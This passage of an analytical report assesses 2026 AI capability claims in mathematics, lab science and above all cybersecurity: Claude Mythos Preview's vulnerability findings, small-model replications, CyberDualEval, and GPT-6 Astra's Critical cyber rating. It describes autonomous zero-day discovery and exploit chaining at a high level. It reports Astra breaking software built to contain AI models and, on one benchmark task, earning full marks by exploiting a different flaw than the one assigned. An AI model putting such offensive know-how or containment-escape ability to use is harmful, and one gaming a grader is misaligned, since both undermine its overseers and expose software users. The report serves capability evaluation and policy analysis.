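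The Erdős set is a rough outside check, since Bloom picked his problems before the release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, including the five that Astra had solved in Epoch AI's own attempts. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release. That suggests a large gain over Astra within about two months, but the two models didn't work under the same rules. Future comparisons will also have to exclude any of these problems whose solutions could have been in a model's training data.

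Other checking has been patchy. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error that invalidated one argument and affected two related papers, and that it revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2 percent of the total, but they include only manuscripts with problems that someone had found. Many manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI concedes that those without them may contain errors. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results. OpenAI also withheld the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so outsiders can't judge how much direction people gave the model.

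OpenAI was more careful with its next major claim, that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. It asked five outside physicists to assess the proof, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked whether the Lean code stated the right problem, which no proof checker can do alone. They published about a million lines of code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they don't claim to understand fully. If the physicists are right that the code states the correct problem, this settles half of another Millennium Prize Problem.

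The largest claim so far came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had accepted it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps that he is not yet expert in. A different user might have made no progress with the same model.

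Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. If that draft is correct, Claude brought the answer forward by less than it first seemed, though it still worked impressively fast.

### Cheaper proteins and a disputed enzyme

An experiment can succeed because of good materials or careful staff, so it is harder to isolate the model's contribution than in a Lean proof. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to look for cheaper ways to make a protein outside living cells. The cost fell 40 percent, from $698 to $422 per gram.

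GPT-5 designed the experiments and interpreted the results. Ginkgo's robots carried out more than 36,000 reactions, and people handled supplies and adjusted procedures. Better materials also contributed to the lower cost, so GPT-5 deserves credit for only part of the $276 saving. If the better materials alone had lowered the cost to $550 (an invented figure), the new recipes would account for only the remaining $128, and even that would partly reflect the ability to test thousands of them.

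To measure how much the model contributed, the experimenters would have to keep the robots, materials and number of reactions the same and change only who or what designs the recipes. A specialist could design them in one group, ordinary optimisation software in another and an older model in a third. If o3 had reached $430, the laboratory would deserve most of the credit. The result does show that GPT-5 could do useful work when robots returned measurements after each round of experiments and it could correct its mistakes in the next. A novice working alone at a bench gets much slower and less reliable feedback.

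On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A later New York Times article, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

Both accounts could be true, since a model can add something to findings that other people gave it. How to judge the model depends on what the group told it. Identifying the system from raw measurements would be strong evidence of scientific ability, but if the group supplied its main conclusion, Claude may have done little more than organise an argument. Someone could test this by giving Claude and an older model the measurements without the interpretation, and having specialists grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The dispute also makes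 such tests harder to arrange, because scientists who think they can't safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work will keep their best problems away from the models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely do so, in connection with Navier–Stokes.

### Everyday judgement

Most research consists of small decisions, such as whether to trust a strange result or which experiment to run next. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) argues that biology benchmarks mostly miss this work because they test narrow skills. LifeSciBench has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with PhDs and reviewed by 453 independent experts. Graders use 19,020 criteria in total, or about 25 per task.

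GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model for the life sciences, had the best pass rate, at 36.1 percent, while GPT-5.5 passed 25.7 percent of the tasks. The difference is about 78 tasks, too many to be luck, but GPT-Rosalind is specialised, so the gain may be weak evidence about newer general-purpose models. LabCritics' *LifeSciBench* points out that OpenAI also built the test, ran it and used it to present its own model.

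A model can do most of the work well and still have a low pass rate. If a pass requires meeting all 25 criteria, and a model meets each one independently 95 percent of the time, it will pass only 28 percent of tasks (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). Raising 95 to 96 percent would lift the pass rate to 36 percent, so a small improvement in care could look like a large gain in ability. For a user, though, the pass rate may be the better guide, because one bad decision can ruin an otherwise sound experiment.

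LabBench, another test of everyday scientific judgement, gives some indication of why models fail. The best model scored 40.8 percent, and one-sentence hints raised scores. One sentence is too short to teach a model much biology. If a hypothetical hint such as "consider what the control sample shows" led a model to the right explanation, the model must already have known how to interpret a control but failed to do so unprompted.

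Let *k* be the share of questions for which the model has the necessary knowledge, and *u* the chance that it uses that knowledge without help. Ignoring lucky guesses, its score is

*k* × *u*

A score of 40.8 percent could mean that the model knows enough to answer 40.8 percent of the questions and always applies what it knows, or that it knows enough for 68 percent and applies it 60 percent of the time. A hint mainly increases how often the model applies what it knows. If the score rises to 54 percent with a hint, the first explanation can't be right, because the model must already have known enough to answer at least 54 percent of the questions.

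This reasoning fails if the hint gives away part of the answer. A model told to look at the control can infer that the temperature and the timing are probably fine, and it might then guess correctly. Giving the same hints to people without training in biology would help to separate this effect from knowledge the model already had. If they improved as much as the models did, the knowledge would be coming from the hints.

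An older model may have relevant knowledge that it doesn't use without a hint. If it performs as well with the hint as a newer model does without it, the newer model has mainly gained judgement about which knowledge to use. That improvement is worth less to a scientist who could have supplied the hint.

### Research that its own authors rejected

Judgement was also the weak point when agents tried to carry out whole research projects. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't copy the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had written the two papers assessed both results and rejected them.

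Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome, so the problem was probably not specific to Anthropic's model. In open-ended research, an agent can write working code and finish every experiment without noticing that the experiments don't answer the question. In Lean, by contrast, software accepts or rejects each proof, and the agent can keep trying.

Two projects are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. Two rejections could occur even with a success rate well above half, and NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of the papers people submit. The original authors had also spent months on their own approach and may have judged the papers harshly. A fairer test would have human researchers attempt the same questions in the same time, with referees who don't know which papers came from agents. It would also need to include newer models, since Astra and the model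 behind the 722 manuscripts both appeared after the July study.

Even the rejected projects could be useful to a researcher who has a good question and little time to program. The agents had done work the researcher might otherwise have given to an assistant, but the researcher would still have to decide what the results meant.

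## Claude Mythos Preview and whether older models could find the same software flaws

Some software flaws are almost as easy to check as a Lean proof. When an input makes a program write outside its own memory, a diagnostic tool detects the error, so nobody has to trust the model that produced the input. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It held back a general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave the model to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could repair their software first. Within two days, a security company replied that small, cheap models could recognise the same flaws.

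### What Anthropic reported in April

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and in cryptography libraries, web applications and video software. For open-source programs, they put the program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model to find a security flaw. They had each copy of the model focus on one file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Each copy could run the program to test suspected flaws. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

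The oldest flaw let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had been there for 27 years. Anthropic found it in a series of about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

The model was less reliable at turning flaws into attacks. It built an exploit that gave full control of a server running FreeBSD, a related operating system, with no human help after the first request. It also combined two to four flaws into a working Linux exploit nearly a dozen times, but those exploits worked only for someone who already had an account on the machine. After several thousand scans, the model couldn't exploit any of the remotely reachable flaws it had found in Linux.

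The figure of "thousands" was partly an extrapolation. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89 percent of them. More than 99 percent of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published digital fingerprints of some reports, which can later prove it had them in April but not that they were correct.

### What reviewers and maintainers found

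By 22 May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent were confirmed as high or critical. The model overstated severity more often than the 198 reports in April had suggested.

The counts have grown a lot since then. The May figures for disclosures and patches come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

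| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, including unreviewed ones | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |

The share of disclosed flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one also rose, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Anthropic attributes the delay to a shortage of people who can check reports and write patches, and some maintainers asked it to slow down. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that so few had patches, and he objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. The November figures cover flaws found by several Claude models, not only Mythos Preview.

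VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, which it compares with all 37,966 findings. That comparison is too harsh, because Anthropic had told maintainers about only 5,087 flaws. The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which seems to lag behind its dashboard. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* had already reported in June that the ledger showed 27 fixes when Anthropic cited 88 published advisories. Slow repair limits how much defenders have gained, but it is weak evidence about whether the flaws are real.

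VulnCheck's doubts about accuracy are stronger. Anthropic claimed in November that 94.2 percent of reviewed findings were true positives, although the ledger listed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. According to the glossary in *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic counts duplicates, and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix, as true positives. This is reasonable for measuring whether a model recognises real flaws, but it overstates how much new information maintainers receive. The duplicates also give the critics some support. VulnCheck attributes them to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports are waiting. If so, those people found the flaws without Anthropic's reports, possibly with other models.

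VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it traced to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the flaws are not very dangerous. But Anthropic tells maintainers about flaws before it publishes them, so the low number could equally mean that the disclosure process works.

Maintainers' experiences differed widely. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that it had found while testing Mythos Preview. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. The results were much less impressive at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, which had received 45 reports by November (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of the 34 reports in VulnCheck's breakdown, curl rejected 19, accepted six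 as low-severity flaws and had not yet decided on nine.

Only 6 of the 25 reports with a verdict, or 24 percent, described a real vulnerability. This is lower than Anthropic's 90.6 percent partly because curl's reports came through a scanning service that Anthropic launched in October, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. New flaws were also unusually hard to find in curl because people had been searching its code with AI for more than a year.

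### Recognising a flaw in an isolated function

AISLE, a start-up that runs its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws, made the main case that smaller models could find the same flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Most of the models were open-weight. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

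The OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depended on two errors interacting. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, explained the whole flaw, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, explained most of it. The others missed essential parts. Qwen3 32B assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly but described the OpenBSD code as sound.

Fort gave each model the single function that contained the flaw, with some context and often a hint about what to consider, so none of them had to search for it. The models answered in one reply and couldn't run the code. Fort himself calls the results an upper bound on what they would do in a fully autonomous scan. He argues that a good system would narrow the search in a similar way before asking a model to judge a function. He may be right, but here the narrowing came from Anthropic's announcement, which had publicly identified the function.

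Fort also concludes that ability in this field is "jagged", with no stable best model, because the ranking changed completely from one task to the next. The evidence is thin, since each task was a single piece of code. A model that is better overall will still fail some questions, so rankings based on single questions would change a good deal even if one model were the best.

### Searching a whole codebase

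An older model may recognise a flaw when shown it and still be unable to find it on its own. The same objection applies to the claim that Sol and Fable could have proved the existence of nonsofic groups. In both cases, people gave the older models the problem after learning that it had a solution. A model searching a codebase has to choose which of many thousands of functions to examine closely, and then notice the flaw without a hint.

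There is better evidence that older models can search for flaws, and much of it comes from Anthropic. TechInformed reported in February 2026 that the company had found more than 500 flaws in open-source software with Claude Opus 4.6. Some had gone undetected for decades, according to Fortune (2026). Carlini and colleagues write that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, including the Linux kernel. AISLE's own system, which used several companies' models, had found more than 180 externally validated flaws in over 30 projects since mid-2025. It found all 12 flaws fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE's specialists built much of their own knowledge into the system, so its record can't show what the models would have done with the simple instructions that Anthropic used.

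AI systems could already find new flaws in real code well before April 2026. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) notes that AI systems in a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software.

The fairest test of whether an older model would have found the same flaws as Mythos Preview would be to repeat the thousand OpenBSD runs with Opus 4.6, but even that could easily mislead. Suppose, with invented rates, that Mythos Preview has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw in any one run and Opus 4.6 has a 1 in 3,000 chance. In a thousand runs, Opus 4.6 would miss the flaw 72 percent of the time, and even Mythos Preview would miss it 37 percent of the time. This calculation treats all runs as alike, although each concentrated on a different file. Evaluators can't distinguish the models well using one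 flaw, so they would need to compare how many flaws each finds across many projects for the same money.

The Firefox results come closest to such a comparison. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. The earlier search missed those flaws, so Mythos Preview is probably better at finding them. But Mozilla may also have searched more of the code, or spent more on the search, the second time. According to Aspen Digital, AISLE has since claimed that widely available models, with good software around them, can match or exceed Mythos's findings in some codebases. That is the right kind of test, though AISLE sells the surrounding software.

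### False alarms and confirmation

A model that flags every function as vulnerable will flag every function with a real flaw. After Fort published his results, a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested more models on the repaired code and published the results.

| Model | Found the flaw in the original code | Recognised the repaired code as safe |
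|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum discussion, pointed out that these models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. The "eight out of eight" result therefore mostly showed that the models were inclined to report flaws whether or not the code had any.

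False alarms matter much more in a search than in a test on one function. If a codebase has *n* functions, *d* of them flawed, and a model flags flawed functions with probability *s* and sound ones with probability *f*, the share of its alarms that are real is

*ds* / (*ds* + (*n* − *d*)*f*)

If a model checked 10,000 functions, found all 5 flawed ones, and also flagged two-thirds of the sound ones, as in Fort's test, it would raise about 6,660 false alarms. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, because the repaired function in the test looks almost identical to a dangerous one and the prompt encouraged the models to find something. But even a 1 percent rate would produce about 100 false alarms, and fewer than 5 percent of all alarms would be real. GPT-OSS-120b's perfect score doesn't show that its false-alarm rate is low, because three correct answers in a row are compatible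 with a rate as high as 63 percent.

Fort responds that the rest of the system should filter out the errors. This works well when a machine can do the filtering. For memory errors, a model can write an input that triggers the suspected flaw, run the program, and discard the report if nothing happens. False alarms then take up computing time rather than maintainers' time. Using this method, Opus 4.6 had already sent Mozilla 112 bug reports, all of which described real bugs. An older model could therefore find and confirm flaws of this type.

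Mistakes in a program's logic are harder to confirm automatically. If a login page lets in the wrong person, the program doesn't crash, and someone has to decide whether it was meant to behave that way. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect check doesn't work for such flaws. A model's own judgement matters most here, and Fort's test gives little reason to trust the small models' judgement.

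### Turning a flaw into an exploit

Anthropic's clearest comparison between model generations tests whether they can exploit flaws that have already been found. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same test, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and came part of the way in another 29 attempts.

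Both models worked on flaws that the older one had found, so better searching can't explain the difference. Luck can't explain it either. However, the 181 successes count attempts rather than different flaws. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer, so none of these exploits alone could have taken over an ordinary user's machine.

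In a second test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview's lead over older models was clearest in the most severe crashes. The company gave each model one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from 1, an ordinary crash, to 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases and level 2 in about 100, but level 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the first two levels, perhaps two to four times as many as either older model, and took complete control of ten programs, which neither older model did.

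Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that an outside research company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance, while Mythos Preview needed none. An expert could therefore have used the older model to attack FreeBSD. Mythos Preview mainly changed what people without that expertise could do. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for remotely exploitable flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. This is an anecdote, with no count of the nights that produced nothing, but it describes the kind of help that thresholds about low-skilled attackers are meant to detect.

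Fort tested only reasoning about exploits. He told the models which of FreeBSD's defences were missing, and all of them recognised that an attack was feasible. He then asked how to deal with a limit on the attack's size. None reached Mythos Preview's solution. Several proposed alternatives that looked plausible, but nobody ran them. Many exploits fail on small details that a written plan leaves out, so these answers are weak evidence that the models could have built a working exploit.

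### CyberDualEval

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) tests the stages separately. The benchmark has 430 tasks based on known flaws and hacking exercises, each with three parts. In the analysis part, a model has to find a flaw without a description of it. In the proof-of-concept part, it gets a description and has to show that the flaw has a visible effect. In the exploit part, it has to build a working exploit. Saebo and colleagues could check the answers to 401 of these parts automatically, usually by running the model's work against both the flawed and the repaired program. This check would have exposed most of the false alarms in Fort's test.

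The best performers were three open-weight models, GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They succeeded on 62 to 68 percent of the lower-risk tasks (analysis and the less dangerous proofs of concept) and 59 to 64 percent of the rest. Five of the seven closed models, including GPT-6 Astra, refused every proof of concept and every exploit, nearly always because the provider's filter stopped them. Their scores on those tasks therefore don't measure their ability.

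In another experiment, Saebo and colleagues gave DeepSeek and MiMo a working proof of concept and asked for an exploit. They had graded each proof by how close it was to an attack. On the 51 tasks in the two most dangerous grades, DeepSeek's successes rose from 29 without the proof to 43 with it, and MiMo's from 32 to 44. Both models also used far fewer tokens. So the stages are separate pieces of work, and help with an earlier one can greatly help someone attempting the next. Yet both models built more than half of the exploits from a description alone.

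This doesn't show that models older than Mythos Preview could have matched it. The three open-weight models came out months later, and the benchmark included neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.6. The tasks are also easier in important ways. Saebo and colleagues told the model which files to search in the analysis tasks they could check, so the benchmark, like Fort's test, skips most of the search stage. Of the 86 exploit tasks with an automatic check, 60 came from a collection of flawed web applications and services, which are generally easier to attack than a modern browser. Public exploits exist for many of the flaws, and a model may have been trained on them. Anthropic had turned to unknown flaws partly for that reason, after Mythos Preview referred to published instructions while exploiting some known ones.

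There is even less evidence about whether older models could chain several flaws together. Neither Fort's tests nor CyberDualEval included a task that clearly required it. Reworr and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that AI systems still needed human guidance to link separate exploits into a complete operation, even though GPT-5 had just finished 25th of 368 teams in an elite hacking contest. Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded with single exploits, which suggests that it would rarely have managed a chain of four.

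### On trend in general, ahead of it in cyber

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry's claims, objected that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend on a general index of AI capability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that progress on its cyber tasks exceeded the earlier trend, and Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through both of its simulated networks.

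Both observations can be correct, because a general index can hide a large gain in one field, as average benchmark scores can in biology. On a hypothetical index of 20 equally weighted tests, gains of 2 points on 19 tests and 30 points on a cyber test would raise the index by only 3.4 points, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation. Marcus's point is a good argument against treating Mythos Preview as a leap in general intelligence, but a much weaker one against Anthropic's specific claim about exploits.

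Carlini and colleagues say they didn't train the model specifically for these skills, and its cyber ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If those improvements were ordinary, the jump from 2 Firefox exploits to 181 still needs an explanation.

One possible explanation is that an exploit requires many steps in a row to go right, so small gains in reliability compound, as they do with LifeSciBench's 25 criteria per task. In a hypothetical exploit with 20 steps, raising the success rate of each step from 80 to 95 percent would raise the overall success rate from about 1 to 36 percent, though a model that can correct its mistakes would do better in both cases. If this is roughly what happened, Opus 4.6 already had most of the individual skills, and a person who corrected it at a few steps could have got much further with it. Other developers' models would also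 have needed only ordinary progress to catch up.

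## Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at its critical cyber level

On 7 August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyber. It had come to that view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, and it published no scores. On 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed Astra was at Critical, which it had not said of any earlier model.

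OpenAI attributes the change to more evidence and tests. It hasn't dated each result, so it may already have had some of them on 7 August. The September announcement cites a perfect score on a benchmark called ExploitBench, results on a newer version, two zero-days that Astra found during the newer test, and attacks on a browser and an operating system supervised by OpenAI's experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out two days later, adds details and an outside test by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities.

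### A perfect score on old flaws

ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws that have already been fixed in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description, the fix, copies of V8 from before and after the fix, and ordinary debugging tools. It doesn't get an example input that triggers the flaw. The model attacks V8 without the rest of the browser.

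A grading program checks for 16 signs of progress, which range from reaching the flawed code, through crashing the target program and reading its memory, to running any code the attacker chooses. The model makes five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt runs code of the attacker's choice, the model gets full marks for that flaw. Otherwise its mark is the share of the 16 signs that it showed across all five attempts. A model that showed half the signs for every flaw would score 50 percent without producing a complete exploit.

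Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. But counting the best of five attempts can hide a lot of unreliability. If Astra succeeded on only 60 percent of its attempts at each flaw, it would fail all five attempts at a given flaw about 1 percent of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01) and would still have a 66 percent chance of a perfect score on all 41 flaws.

The bigger worry is that Astra's training data may have included some of the answers, since security researchers often publish accounts of how they exploited old flaws. OpenAI thinks this may have inflated the score and describes one task in which Astra failed to build an exploit for the assigned flaw. Astra then exploited a different published flaw from memory and ran its own code, which earns full marks.

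ExploitGym, a separate benchmark with 869 challenges, has stricter rules. A model has to break into a remote target, partial progress earns nothing, and an AI judge rejects any success that relies on a flaw other than the intended one. Astra scored 42.4 percent, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The two scores aren't directly comparable because most of ExploitGym concerns software other than V8, but 42.4 percent is probably the better guide to how often Astra can exploit a flaw it has been told about.

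### Twenty newer flaws

Because of these concerns, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran arbitrary code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts, apparently on the same set.

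Scoring could explain much of the fall from 100 to 31.5 percent, because the first figure is based on the best of five attempts and the second on every attempt. If Astra had a 31.5 percent chance of success on each attempt at every flaw, it would exploit about 85 percent of the flaws at least once in five tries (1 − 0.685⁵ ≈ 0.85). That share would be lower if some flaws were much harder than others. Memory or harder flaws could explain the rest of the fall, so it doesn't show that memory accounted for two-thirds of the perfect score.

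The newer set is stronger evidence than the perfect score because Astra couldn't have read about these flaws in training, so it had to work out the exploits itself. The newer set is also hard enough that a better model could still score higher. But it covers only 20 flaws in one program. Those flaws were also public by the time of the test, while OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns zero-days.

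During the test, Astra also found two zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, and used them in its exploits. OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers. This shows that Astra can find new flaws in heavily examined software, but the test was not a search for zero-days, so we can't tell from it how often Astra would find them if asked.

### A browser and an operating system

OpenAI's experts then tested that ability directly. They gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents to share the work. The experts could step in for safety and to check results, but not to suggest ideas or steer the research. This tests independence much more strictly than ordinary security work with AI, in which a researcher chooses where to look and stops the model from wasting time.

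Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws in the browser and combine them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. The attack got past the browser's sandbox, the barrier that Anthropic had left out when it compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on Firefox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours.

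For the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to build an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether the exploit used one flaw or several, but both describe the flaws as previously unknown.

These impressive results come closer to the definition of Critical than any benchmark score does. However, the experts intervened once, when they noticed that the browser lacked protections. Without their help, Astra would have finished with an attack that might not have worked on an ordinary computer. OpenAI also describes the targets as "including" a browser and an operating system and doesn't give the number of failures, so the success rate is unknown.

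Astra had the source code in both tests, which attackers often lack for commercial software. Having the code may have helped less than it seems, because Astra also did well on SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code. It fully solved 99.2 percent of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7 percent for Sol.

OpenAI doesn't report testing Sol on the same browser and operating system. The two attacks therefore show what Astra can do, but not that Sol would have failed with 64 subagents and 41 hours. OpenAI had rated Sol only High at its release, but it may never have tested Sol under such favorable conditions.

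A smaller internal test, Sandbox Bench, does compare the two models. Its 22 challenges are based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses to contain its own models, such as programs that read files or control network traffic. Astra broke 10 of them and Sol broke one. If the models were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 4 times in 1,000. All but one of the flaws were zero-days, so at least nine of Astra's ten successes used a zero-day.

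### Irregular's test

Irregular tested both models on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge gives the model a goal that evaluators can check, such as reading certain data. The challenges have no planted flaws or set route to the goal, so success may require finding a new flaw or using a known one in a realistic setting. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* groups the challenges by expected difficulty.

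| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved, of 226 | 34 | 86 |

Astra solved 38 percent of the challenges and Sol 15 percent, and Astra did better at every level except Elite. The levels seem to be a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for these models. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The rise on Hard challenges, from 17 percent for Sol to 39 percent for Astra, is a real gain, but it doesn't show that Astra can solve a more difficult class of problem.

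Seven Elite challenges are also too few to establish a limit. A model that solves 35 percent of such challenges would still fail all seven about 5 percent of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05).

Irregular describes in general terms several zero-days that Astra found and Sol didn't. One let an attacker with network access run commands on a server through a widely used database program. Another let a phone app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. A third let an attacker run code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so it wouldn't have been a complete attack on an ordinary computer.

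Each success with Astra would cost about a third as much as with Sol if their tokens were priced the same. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much, so the true figure is probably closer to two-thirds. Astra also had more successes than Sol.

Irregular was not fully independent of OpenAI, because it needed the company's cooperation to test a model that the public couldn't yet use. It writes that it "worked with OpenAI" on the evaluation and thanks the company for its commitment to testing. Neither company's account mentions payment. Still, Irregular wrote its own challenges, and its conclusion doesn't entirely suit OpenAI. It found that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

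### How the evidence fits the definition

Most of this evidence relates to the first of the two ways to reach Critical, which requires a model to develop zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention.

OpenAI's summary of its finding follows the zero-day route but is easier to satisfy. It describes a model that can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This wording allows some human intervention and doesn't require the systems to be critical.

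Astra clearly meets the condition about working zero-day exploits. The flaws also varied widely in severity, from ones that allowed tampering with text messages to ones that gave full control of a computer. Astra nearly meets the condition about human intervention, since the experts' only known contribution to the attacks was to point it at the official version of the browser.

OpenAI and Irregular report conflicting evidence on whether Astra can succeed against hardened targets. OpenAI describes both the browser and the operating system as "hardened", while Irregular saw no success against anything fully hardened. Both reports could be accurate, because neither company defines the word precisely and they tested different systems. Resources may also have mattered, since OpenAI let Astra use the web and run dozens of subagents for more than a day, while Irregular's tests had no public internet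 access. If that explains the difference, Irregular's result reflects the test conditions more than a limit of the model.

It is even harder to judge which systems count as "critical". Browsers and operating systems run in banks and power stations, so a serious flaw in one could matter more than a flaw in specialised equipment. But an intruder who controls an office computer still has to reach the machinery. OpenAI's worst cases are an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial equipment, and a break-in to financial systems that costs billions of dollars. The tests on browsers, operating systems and databases provide the most evidence about the first.

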